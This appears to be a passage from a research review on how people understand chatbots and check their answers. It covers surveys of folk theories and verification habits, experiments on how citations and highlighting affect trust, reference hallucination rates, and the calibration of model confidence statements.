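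A single-choice question also can't record a mixture of beliefs. Several of Degachi's interviewees described both a statistical model and a database, and would have had to pick one. ChatGPT could search the web by August 2025, so respondents who had seen it do so had some reason to choose "looking up". The word "guessing" may have put off some respondents who knew roughly how a model works but thought its answers were too good to be guesses. The 45 per cent therefore probably includes people whose understanding of the product was incomplete rather than wrong.

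### What users know that non-users don't

Regular users did no better on this question than anyone else, with 27 per cent choosing the right description and 44 per cent choosing the database. But frequent users and college graduates were more likely to be right about how the model had learned to write. Among all respondents, 39 per cent correctly said that AI had read huge amounts of text, while 33 per cent thought programmers had written rules for it and 23 per cent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. A person can know that a model learned from text and still believe that it stores and consults that text, which is the memorisation belief that Lin describes.

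About half of the respondents (51 per cent) knew what it means when an AI hallucinates. Another 21 per cent thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18 per cent thought it means that too many questions have overwhelmed the AI. Non-users scored slightly higher than users (52 to 49 per cent), but the gap is too small to mean much. White-collar workers did better than blue-collar and service workers. The question tests vocabulary, and plenty of people who have never heard the term must know that chatbots get things wrong.

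*How do people think AI works?* suggests that people who think AI looks up answers in a database are likely to trust those answers too much. That is plausible, but the analysis does not compare how much people with different theories trusted or checked the answers. In a March 2026 poll of Americans (Quinnipiac University, 2026), 76 per cent said they could trust AI-generated information hardly ever or only some of the time, and 21 per cent said most or almost all of the time. If nearly half the country still pictured a database, many of those people must have thought it unreliable. The two polls questioned different people several months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against the idea that the lookup theory leads to blanket trust.

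No later poll of the public or of workers seems to have repeated the question. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 what AI brings to mind, and the answers ranged from chatbots to smartwatches and science fiction. The survey did not ask how AI produces an answer. According to Search Engine Journal's report on Pew's figures, 38 per cent of employed adults use chatbots for work tasks. We therefore have a fair idea of how many workers use these tools, but almost no evidence of how many of them think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

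### Critical thinking in 936 work tasks

The most detailed survey of how workers treat AI output covers confidence rather than folk theories. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each £10 for a questionnaire that took 43 minutes on average. Almost all (97 per cent) used ChatGPT, and about 72 per cent were under 35. The largest occupational group, nearly a fifth of the sample, worked in computing and mathematics, so many respondents had more technical training than the workers of most interest here.

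Each participant described three real tasks, if possible one in which the AI created something, one in which it found or handled information, and one in which it gave advice. After discarding vague and duplicate descriptions, the researchers had 936 tasks. Participants said they had done some critical thinking in 555 of these, or 59 per cent.

Critical thinking covers much more than verification. Before answering, participants read examples of it, such as checking the tone of an email, testing the accuracy of code and looking for bias in data. Some also counted setting a clear goal, rewording a prompt, or making a draft sound less like a machine as critical thinking. Of the 319 participants, 125 described judging the output against objective requirements, such as whether code ran or whether a document met a client's brief, and 77 described applying a more subjective standard, such as whether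 a suggestion would work in a care home with a small budget.

In their answers, 114 people mentioned comparing information with something outside the model. One was a nurse who had used ChatGPT to write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients and checked it against her hospital's guidelines. Others consulted manuals or searched the web. But the researchers also counted people who relied on what they already knew, and a few who asked another AI tool, which is weaker evidence, for the reasons given earlier. Only 23 people said they examined the sources the model itself had cited, which is the check the office worker with five references needs.

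These counts are minimums because they come from open-ended answers, and many of the tasks involved no sources. Still, the 59 per cent does not measure how often workers verify what a model tells them, and the true share is probably lower.

### Confidence in the tool and in oneself

For every task, participants gave three ratings from 1 to 5: how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate what it produced. Lee and colleagues then used logistic regression, a method for relating several factors at once to a yes-or-no outcome. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If p is the chance that a participant reported critical thinking, the model has this form:

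log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline − 0.69 × (confidence in the AI) + 0.26 × (confidence in oneself) + 0.31 × (confidence in evaluating) + other factors

Each participant has a separate baseline because three tasks from the same person are likely to be similar. A coefficient is the change in the logarithm of the odds when its factor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. That one-unit rise multiplies the odds by e raised to the power of the coefficient.

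For confidence in the AI, exp(−0.69) is about 0.5, so one more point of confidence halves the odds. Take someone with a 59 per cent chance of thinking critically about a task. The odds are 0.59 / 0.41, or about 1.44. Half of that is 0.72, which corresponds to a chance of 0.72 / 1.72, or about 42 per cent. The same calculation for the other factors gives the following results:

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Chance, starting from 59 per cent |
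|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI for the task (one point) | −0.69 | 0.50 | 42 per cent |
| Confidence in doing the task oneself (one point) | 0.26 | 1.30 | 65 per cent |
| Confidence in evaluating the output (one point) | 0.31 | 1.36 | 66 per cent |
| Tendency to reflect on one's work (one standard deviation) | 0.52 | 1.68 | 71 per cent |
| General trust in generative AI (one standard deviation) | −0.01 | 0.99 | 59 per cent |

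Of the task ratings, confidence in the AI makes the largest difference, and an equal rise in self-confidence does not cancel it. When both rise by one point, the figure falls from 59 to about 48 per cent. The evidence for the two self-confidence results is also weaker, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons, against less than 0.001 for confidence in the AI. The type of task and the worker's age, gender and occupation made no clear difference.

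General trust in AI had no detectable link with critical thinking after controlling for the other factors. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ratings for each task already accounted for any effect of general trust. A worker may trust ChatGPT with grammar but not with tax law, and an overall score averages the two. Polls on trust therefore need careful interpretation. People who distrust AI may still use it, either checking what it gives them or using it where a mistake would matter little. This could explain why 51 per cent of Americans use AI for research when so few trust it most of the time, which Quinnipiac's analysts found striking.

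The survey also asked how much effort each kind of thinking took compared with doing the task without AI. Participants reported that evaluating and checking quality took less effort in 55 per cent of the tasks to which it applied and more in 16 per cent. Those who were more confident in the AI reported a larger reduction in effort. It is unclear whether the AI made checking easier or people did less of it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some participants confused the ease of using the tool with the ease of thinking critically about its output, often when they were satisfied with the answer.

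### The reasons people give

When participants explained why they had thought critically, 116 mentioned bad outcomes they wanted to avoid. For example, a pharmacist who used ChatGPT for her professional development records double-checked them because a faulty entry could lead to suspension. The second most common reason was to improve the work (74 people), and only 13 wanted to learn something for next time.

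The most common reason for not doing so, which 83 people gave, was that they trusted or relied on the AI. Some of this trust was based on experience. One participant, who had asked for a passage to sound more professional, knew that ChatGPT could do this easily and "just never thought about it". Another 55 people thought the task was too trivial.

Other people faced obstacles that a more accurate theory alone would not have removed. Lack of time came up in 44 answers, including one from a sales representative who used AI to meet a daily quota. Eleven people said checking was not their job, including one who wrote marketing copy that another part of the team would verify. That arrangement is reasonable if the team knows about it. Another 58 had trouble inspecting the output, often because they didn't know the subject, and 72 could not get the model to improve an answer they knew was poor.

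Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked open questions about the same decisions. Their online survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025, used ChatGPT as its example, and reached 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Most had jobs, and about a quarter were students. The researchers recruited them through their own university, LinkedIn and email. A large number of volunteers does not make a sample representative, although the researchers believe that the number and variety of participants make the results representative of people from similar backgrounds. The sample was also unusually well informed, as 82 per cent of its ChatGPT users already knew about hallucinations.

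The stakes mattered here too. About 11 per cent said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70 to 80 per cent when the answer had to be correct. Another would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions outside their own knowledge, but relied on it for everyday questions and purchases. When these people describe their trust, they seem to be describing how much an error would matter.

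Expertise affects both whether people want to check an answer and whether they can. The participant who wouldn't trust ChatGPT on unfamiliar subjects was right to be wary, but people are also least able to recognise mistakes on those subjects. This fits Lee's finding about self-confidence. People who can do the task themselves have something to compare the answer with, whereas several of Lee's participants doubted their own grammar or their ability to write a legal letter and accepted what the AI gave them.

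Ryser and colleagues add intuition, by which they mean a quick judgement based on experience. Among participants who had met hallucinations, 58 per cent said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and 5 per cent relied on intuition or common sense. Intuition takes no extra effort and may well prompt someone to look further, but it works only on errors that look wrong, and invented references often don't. The 18 per cent of users who said they had never experienced a hallucination may have encountered one without noticing.

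Participants also reacted differently to learning about hallucinations. Trust stayed the same for 49 per cent of them, fell slightly for 20 per cent and fell sharply for 31 per cent. Some of the last group had not known about the problem until they saw an example in the survey. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts and now wondered whether to stop using it. Correct information can evidently lead people to rely on a model too little, as well as to check its output. We also cannot tell from a statement made minutes after a surprise what the person did the following week.

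### How many people say they check

The share of people who say they check AI output varies widely with the question asked. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and over half reported mistakes at work because they relied on it too much. They also cite an index by EY, another accounting firm, in which fewer than a third of users, and 27 per cent in Germany, regularly verified what AI produced. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, Fan and Liu (2026) report that 91.6 per cent of 313 university students in China agreed that they verify AI output.

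The difference may come partly from who took part, but the questions differ just as much. The KPMG figure counts people regardless of how often they skip the check, so the 66 per cent could include both someone who once sent an unread summary and someone who never checks anything. The EY figure counts only people with a regular habit. Fan and Liu, two university researchers, asked students whether they agreed with a statement that appeared alongside others about academic integrity. A student would have to be unusually frank to disagree. Lee and colleagues asked participants for a particular task, which makes it harder to give a flattering general answer, though the participants had just read several examples of good practice.

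Fan and Liu also asked students whether they had become better at evaluating the accuracy of AI output, and 74.4 per cent agreed. They take the gap between the two figures as a sign that performing checks is not the same as being able to judge an answer. That is sensible, but the gap doesn't establish it, because the 74.4 per cent figure describes improvement while the other describes current practice. A student who was always good at spotting errors would have no improvement to report.

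Their interviews with 18 of the students, in July and August 2026, are better evidence. One student who had received false references now asked for a link to each paper and checked that the paper existed. Others recalculated figures or went back to the original sources. But one compared the outputs of several AI tools, and another treated agreement between AI answers as a kind of check. A student who had accepted a wrong answer about tax law concluded that judging such answers requires knowledge of the field. All of these students could honestly have agreed that they verify AI output, so that agreement alone wouldn't show how they check it.

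The same ambiguity appears in a survey of 2,127 American adults from Prolific, which the marketing firm Clear Spark Digital ran in April 2026. A Google search was by far the most popular way to verify an answer, but 41 per cent of AI users said they verified by asking the same tool follow-up questions, and 15 per cent by asking a different AI tool. These percentages are only a rough indication, because the firm is not a research body and its participants were not a random sample. Still, they suggest that questioning the chatbot, which also came up in interviews, is common enough to inflate the rate of checking in any survey that asks people whether they "verify" without asking how.

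People also report the consequences of not checking. In a nationally representative survey of 500 American users of language models in January 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University found that 23 per cent had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on a model's output. This figure includes only the mistakes that people discovered. In the same survey, 33 per cent felt they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that the share who felt this way was 39 per cent when the centre polled users again in May 2026. Feeling dependent may prompt people to check more, or it may just accompany checking less.

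### Do people who say they check find the errors?

People may flatter themselves in surveys, and one way to address this is to test whether their answers predict performance. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item questionnaire and tested it in six studies with 1,341 participants in total. It measures three tendencies: verifying the content and sources of AI output, wanting to understand how the models work and where they fail, and reflecting on the wider consequences of relying on them. Scores tended to be higher among people who used AI more often.

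In the last of the six studies, participants did a fact-checking task with a GPT-based chatbot. Those with higher scores used more verification strategies and used them more often. They also judged more accurately what was true. The result about strategies is partly circular, since a questionnaire about verifying ought to predict verifying. The accuracy result is more valuable because participants can't become more accurate by wanting to look good. Self-reports of checking are therefore somewhat informative, at least when they come from a carefully built scale rather than a single question that nearly everyone answers the same way.

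The scale also comes closer than the other surveys to connecting checking with ideas about how models work. Lau and colleagues argue that people who want to know how a model is trained, what information it draws on and which tasks it can't do will be better at judging when to doubt it. But the scale measures the wish to understand, and a curious person may still have the wrong theory. The overall score combines curiosity with verification and reflection, so we cannot tell from its link with accuracy how much curiosity contributed.

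### Confidence is not a theory

The two main surveys do not show that the lookup theory reduces checking, because neither links the theory to confidence in the AI. The August 2025 poll found that nearly half of Americans think AI looks up its answers, and Lee and colleagues found that workers who are confident in the AI think less critically about its output. But Lee and colleagues did not ask participants how they thought the AI worked, and the pollsters did not ask people about particular tasks and what they had done to check them.

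A worker may be confident in ChatGPT without any theory of how it works, perhaps because it has corrected the grammar in fifty earlier emails without a mistake. Some answers in Lee's survey do reveal a folk theory. Two participants, for example, assumed that the output would consistently reflect the data sources it referred to. Other answers reveal a theory that encourages checking. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws had concluded that AI "tends to make up information to agree with" the user's argument, and spent valuable time verifying by hand. The 83 people who cited trust or reliance include both those with a theory and those relying on past results, and the researchers did not count the two groups separately.

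The influence may also run from checking to confidence. People who check the AI's work will find errors and rate it lower, while people who never check will find none and keep rating it highly. This would produce a negative coefficient even if confidence had no effect on behaviour. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation.

A task done without critical thinking is also not necessarily a failure of oversight. A check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the value of the time spent checking. Suppose that one tidied-up email in fifty contains a mistake that takes 20 minutes to fix. The expected loss is 0.4 minutes per email, so spending two minutes checking each one wastes time. Now suppose that one reference in five is invented and that each invented reference wastes an eight-hour working day. The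 expected loss is 96 minutes per reference, so a ten-minute check is worthwhile if it would expose the invention. These numbers are made up, but most of the reasons workers give fit the calculation. The stakes determine the loss from an error, a quota makes the time spent checking more valuable, and confidence in the AI is the worker's estimate of how unlikely an error is.

A folk theory can do harm by distorting that estimate. Someone who thinks a language model works like a database, for example, may skip the check no matter how much is at stake. Measuring how often this happens requires knowing whether the output was correct. Lee and colleagues did not inspect the output, so the 381 tasks without critical thinking may include many harmless shortcuts and an unknown number of errors that users accepted.

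Lee and colleagues also object that if low-stakes work is left unchecked, a worker who never examines an easy answer may be unable to examine a hard one. They draw on Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that machines that take over routine work deprive people of the practice they need when something goes wrong. This is a serious argument for checking more than the calculation justifies, but a one-time survey can't show whether anyone's skills have declined.

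## Experiments on references and links

Unlike the surveys, an experiment can show whether references cause people to trust an answer more. In two experiments from March 2024, some people saw answers with references and others saw answers without them. The references raised trust slightly in both experiments. Whether that extra trust is misplaced depends on how good the references are, which depends partly on where they come from.

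### How a reference gets into an answer

The five references in the staff turnover report could have got there in three ways. If the model had no retrieval, it wrote them from its weights. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) says that users of such a model face a "source barrier", because they can't easily verify the answer and have to trust it.

With retrieval, software finds the pages first, and the model can cite text it has received.

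Software can also add references after the model has written the answer, by sending the answer to a search engine and listing the top results. The pages are real and usually on the right subject, but the model didn't use them to write the answer.

A model with web search may still write a link from its weights. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found signs of this when they tested links from ten models and agents. Every dead link from four of OpenAI's search models led to an address with no record of ever having existed. A model that only repeated links from its search results would sometimes cite a real page that had since disappeared, as Anthropic's models did. Rao and colleagues couldn't confirm this explanation because they couldn't look inside the products, and they had only about 300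 to 400 links from each of the four models.

### Three ways a reference can fail

A cited source may not exist. Opening the link or looking up the title in a library catalogue will usually reveal this, though a dead link may also belong to a real page that has moved. Rao and colleagues distinguished invented links from moved pages by looking for old copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. Depending on the model, 5 to 18 per cent of links did not open, and 3 to 13 per cent had no archived copy and had probably never existed. Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate of probably invented links, at about 13 per cent. It gave an average of 113 links per question. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5 per cent.

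The models in that comparison are now old. For *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026), a researcher put 100 health questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in January 2026 and asked for sources with links. The team excluded only 3 of the 618 sources because their pages would not open. The questions differed from those in the earlier comparison, so this doesn't prove a trend, but dead links may be becoming rare in the best products.

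References without links can be much less reliable. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 13 models produced invalid computer science references at rates from 14 to 95 per cent. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out that readers can hardly tell invalid references from real ones.

Many people check an answer by asking a chatbot about it. *GhostCite* tested this by giving each of 13 models 100 references, half of them real, and asking which were valid. With web search switched on, the models were right 38 per cent of the time on average, which is worse than guessing at random. ERNIE scored highest, at 56 per cent, but only because it rejected nearly everything, including all 50 false references and 44 of the 50 real ones. When Rao and colleagues gave models a small program that tests whether a link works, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1 per cent. The program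 doesn't check whether the linked page supports the claim.

A source may exist and still not support the claim. To find out, someone has to open the page and compare the relevant passage with the answer. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot, which searches the web. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and assumed that a link to a health service site was reliable. The link worked, but the page was about "Sage and Thyme", a mnemonic for talking to people in distress.

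This failure is common. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. They used a language model to grade the citations, and its grades agreed well with those of human graders on a sample. By its grades, 30.6 per cent of the citations misrepresented their source, with rates for individual models from 12.3 to 44.9 per cent. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all, so a quick look at the page should catch many of the bad ones. If each of the office worker's five references had a 30.6 per cent chance of misrepresenting its source, independently of the others, the chance that all five were faithful would be 0.694⁵, or about 16 per cent.

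A source may also support the claim but be a poor one. Readers can check this by asking who published the page, why, and whether that kind of source is good enough for the claim. Seo and colleagues found that 27.1 per cent of citations were to a type of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. When they asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

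Passing one of these checks is very weak evidence of passing the others. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source 8.0 per cent of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources more often (30.1 per cent) but misrepresented its sources less often (12.3 per cent). Users who judge an answer by the reputation of the sites it cites, as most of CNTI's interviewees did, would trust GPT-5's answers too much.

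Specialist tools have these problems too. Legal research tools are usually said to hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, a figure that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. That figure is for older versions of the products, but no newer one seems to have replaced it. The library also lists the kinds of false citation that one legal database plans to label, including a false case name with a real citation, an invented quotation from a real case and an invented ruling in a real case. A lawyer who only looked up the citation would find a real case each time. Adding search doesn't necessarily solve this. In a test of Chinese legal research reports, *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) found that systems that gave more references tended to give less trustworthy ones.

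### Citations that few people looked at

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people recruited through Prolific each asked ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Software added the citations afterwards as small numbers, which showed a web address only when someone pointed the mouse at them. Some participants got the real search results, while others got addresses picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

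Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The averages were 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

The paper seems to contradict itself about random citations. Its abstract states that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the analysis finds that random citations lowered trust. These statements use different comparisons, as the regression shows:

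trust = baseline + 0.394 × (has a citation) − 0.268 × (citation is random) + other factors

An answer with a valid citation scores 0.394 points higher than one with no citation. If the citation is random, the gain is 0.268 points smaller, which leaves 0.126 points.

However, the abstract claims more than the experiment shows. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the 0.126 differs from zero, and a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that it could be due to chance. They also analysed about 3,000 ratings as if they were independent, although each participant gave ten, so all their results look more certain than they are. The experiment gives fair evidence that valid citations raise trust, but it does not settle what effect random ones have.

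Few participants could have known that a citation was random, because they checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8 per cent). Pointing the mouse at a citation number counted as a check. The paper gives no figures for opening the cited page, so participants probably compared even fewer answers with a source. Participants with five citations were more likely to check at least once (59 of 101) than those with one (24 of 96), but some checks may have been accidental, and five numbers are easier to point at by accident than one.

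People checked so few citations that it is hard to explain why answers with random citations scored lower. If people noticed the problem in only a tenth of these answers, those answers would have had to lose an average of about 2.7 points to lower the overall average by 0.268. But the answers with random citations that people checked still averaged 7.55. Much of the gap may be a chance difference between the two groups of participants.

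Participants gave lower ratings to answers they checked. Ding and colleagues see this as support for the idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Participants may have checked answers they already doubted, but what they found may also have lowered their trust. Those who found a random address did not trust the chatbot any less on later questions, so one irrelevant source apparently did not change their general view of it.

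People check few references even when their task is to judge accuracy. In a small preliminary study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and did not mention references. The students pointed at references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 22 per cent, and clicked on about 12 per cent. A later section covers how often people click on real sites.

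### The same answers with different additions

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, kept the text of the answers constant. They collected nine answers from Google's AI search in January 2024, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and showed them to 4,927 American adults recruited through Prolific. The sample matched the national population closely in gender and ethnicity but had too few people over 65.

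One group saw the plain AI answers, and five others each saw the same text with one change. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was from 1 to 7, and the average of these ratings measured trust. They also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table shows how each group's ratings differed from those of the group that saw the plain answers.

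| What participants saw | Trust | Willingness to share | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to references | +0.091 | +0.121 | +5.9 |
| Coloured highlighting of certain and uncertain statements | −0.157 | −0.179 | −5.1 |
| The percentage of users who found the information helpful | +0.018 | +0.022 | −1.7 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 | −1.3 |
| The same text as an ordinary search result | +0.043 | +0.141 | −2.5 |

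References had a real but very small effect, less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and their validity made no detectable difference. However, the researchers made an answer "invalid" by replacing only one of its links. In five of the seven answers they altered, the new link was broken, and in the other two it led to an irrelevant page. The result for broken links is fairly precise, but the estimate for irrelevant pages is too uncertain to rule out an effect as large as that of the references themselves. The experiment therefore shows that people overlook one bad link among good ones, but not that an entirely invented list would be just as convincing.

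The abstract also states that highlighting lowered trust whether it signalled high or low confidence. Green marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. No answer had only green, so the effect of signalling high confidence alone is unknown. Trust was 0.338 points lower with only orange than with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, almost all of the overall 0.157-point fall in trust came from the answers with only orange.

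Ratings attributed to other users had no effect on trust on average, because favourable ratings raised it and unfavourable ones lowered it. Each rating was a randomly generated percentage of users said to have found the information helpful. Trust was 0.213 points lower when the percentage was between 5 and 35 than when it was between 65 and 95.

The group that read an explanation is the most relevant to folk theories, because the researchers tried to change what these participants knew about the system. Before seeing any answers, they read a text adapted from Google's description, in which they learned that the system supports its output with high-quality web results, which reduces hallucination, but can still misinterpret sources or show bias. On average, the explanation did not affect trust or willingness to share the answers, but people without a college degree and people who had never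 used generative AI became more willing to share them.

The result suggests that a company's general account of its technology won't make users more cautious, but other explanations might. This text combined reassurance with warnings, which may have cancelled each other out, and it gave no advice on what to check. The answers that followed also had no links to sources.

People who trusted an answer more spent slightly less time on it, about one second less per extra point of trust on a page that took most of a minute. Li and Aral's click counts are hard to interpret because they include clicks on the rating questions. The group with explanations clicked less than the group with plain answers, although neither had links to open. Participants with references spent about six seconds longer on each answer, which is enough time to glance at a list of sources but not to read a source.

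### What people take a link to mean

Both experiments measured the effect of references on trust, but not what participants thought a reference was. A link can persuade people in at least three ways. They may take it as proof that the system looked the answer up, which is the folk theory from the interviews. They may think an answer that anyone can check is less likely to be wrong, even if they don't check it themselves. Or they may associate footnotes with careful professional writing.

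The students in Seymour and colleagues' study showed traces of all three. The most common view was that Copilot had run a search and summarised the results, which is roughly what it does. One student liked being able to check the answer, with "actual data I can trace". Another would not open the links because the answer already had the information they needed. Seymour and colleagues add that students are used to academic papers, where citations are normally accurate.

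The results from Ding and colleagues fit all of these explanations. In about nine out of ten answers with citations, participants saw only a number, not the address behind it, so the site's reputation can't have influenced them. They could still have taken the number as a sign of a search, a chance to check or a professional style.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one feature at a time. If only one of them were true, trust should change as follows:

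| What the answer shows | Link as proof of lookup | Link as a chance to check | Link as professional style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice that the system searched the web, but no sources | Rises | No change | No change |
| Working links with a note that software added them afterwards | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Names of sources that nobody can open or identify | Rises | No change | Rises |
| Formal layout without any sources | No change | No change | Rises |

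*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 people saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with sources, with some signal of confidence, or with neither. Sources and confidence signals both had a small effect on how people judged the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. This suggests that people use a source as a substitute for knowing whether the answer is correct. It also counts somewhat against professional style as an explanation, since a more polished answer should have kept some of its appeal. But the experiment did not vary whether the system had consulted the source before answering, so it can't separate the effect of proof that the system looked something up from the effect of giving people a chance to check the answer.

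An experiment of this kind should also record what people do, because trust ratings are a poor substitute. In *PaperTrail* (2026), showing the evidence for each claim lowered participants' trust in the model but did not measurably change how much they relied on it. A better test would include a false statement that the linked page plainly contradicts and record who opens the page and who corrects the statement.

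The results would help in choosing a remedy. A worker who takes links as proof that the system looked up the sources might check more after learning that software sometimes adds links after the answer is written. A worker who is satisfied that someone could check already knows that nobody has, and would gain little from learning more about how the system works. Making checking quicker, or making one named person responsible for it, would probably help that worker more.

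## Experiments on expressions of confidence

An office worker who is given a link can at least open it. If the assistant instead writes "I am 85 per cent confident" under the report on staff turnover, the worker has only the figure and must decide how far to trust it. The figure may come from a measurement, or the model may have written it the same way it wrote the report.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

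A confidence signal is anything that shows a user how sure the model is. Some signals come from the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them so they add up to one. If A has a probability of 0.40 and the other three letters share 0.10, the model's confidence in A is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. For an open question, the software can give the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true". Token probabilities depend on wording as well as facts. A model that could just as easily write "resigned" or "left" may give each word a middling probability even though both are correct.

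When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, the model generates a number or phrase one token at a time, like the rest of its reply. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that such statements imitate the way people express certainty in the training text. The model may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside the models it examined, but the internal pattern that carried this information had almost nothing in common with the pattern behind the stated figure.

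The product can also calculate a score of its own. It might generate several answers and measure how often they agree, or compare the answer with search results, as Google did for the coloured highlighting that Li and Aral tested. It may then turn the score into a label such as "high confidence", or hide low-scoring results. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to find out what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them. Users can't find this out, because "85%" looks the same on the screen however it was calculated.

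### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good or bad in two different ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (answers in the group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

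Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

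Suppose a person gives five answers a confidence rating of 0.9 and another five a rating of 0.6, and three answers in each group are right. The first group's ratings are 0.3 too high and the second group's are exactly right, so the calibration error is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0, or 0.15. The six right answers and four wrong ones form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in six pairs, the lower rating in six, and the same rating in twelve. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (6 + ½ × 12) / 24, or 0.5, which means the ratings do not separate right answers from wrong ones even though the calibration error looks modest.

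Two other ways of rating the same ten answers show how far the measures can diverge:

| Ratings | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five answers and 0.6 for five, with three right in each group | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the six right answers and 0.8 for the four wrong ones | 0.38 | 1 |

Someone who knows that a model is right 60 per cent of the time can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer 60 per cent confidence. This helps them decide whether to use the model, but an office worker with twenty minutes to check five references needs to know which to look up first. That requires discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are more likely to be right.

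*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model whose confidence signal is well calibrated but only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. The model gets a quarter of its answers wrong. Withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate to 5 per cent would also withhold more than half of its right answers. The paper puts the AUC of confidence signals on realistic factual questions mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

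### How well the signals track accuracy

The confidence figures that models write tend to be less reliable than their token probabilities. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared the two in four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities, from 0.51 to 0.68 for numbers the models wrote, and from 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings on a scale of phrases. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 reported a confidence of 100 for more than 98 per cent of its answers.

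In a second step, each model received its answer again and could either submit it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, showed the same pattern. Kumaran concludes that the stated figure mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. It would therefore be more accurate for a worker to read "90 per cent" as a sign that the model would submit the answer than as a 90 per cent chance that the answer is right.

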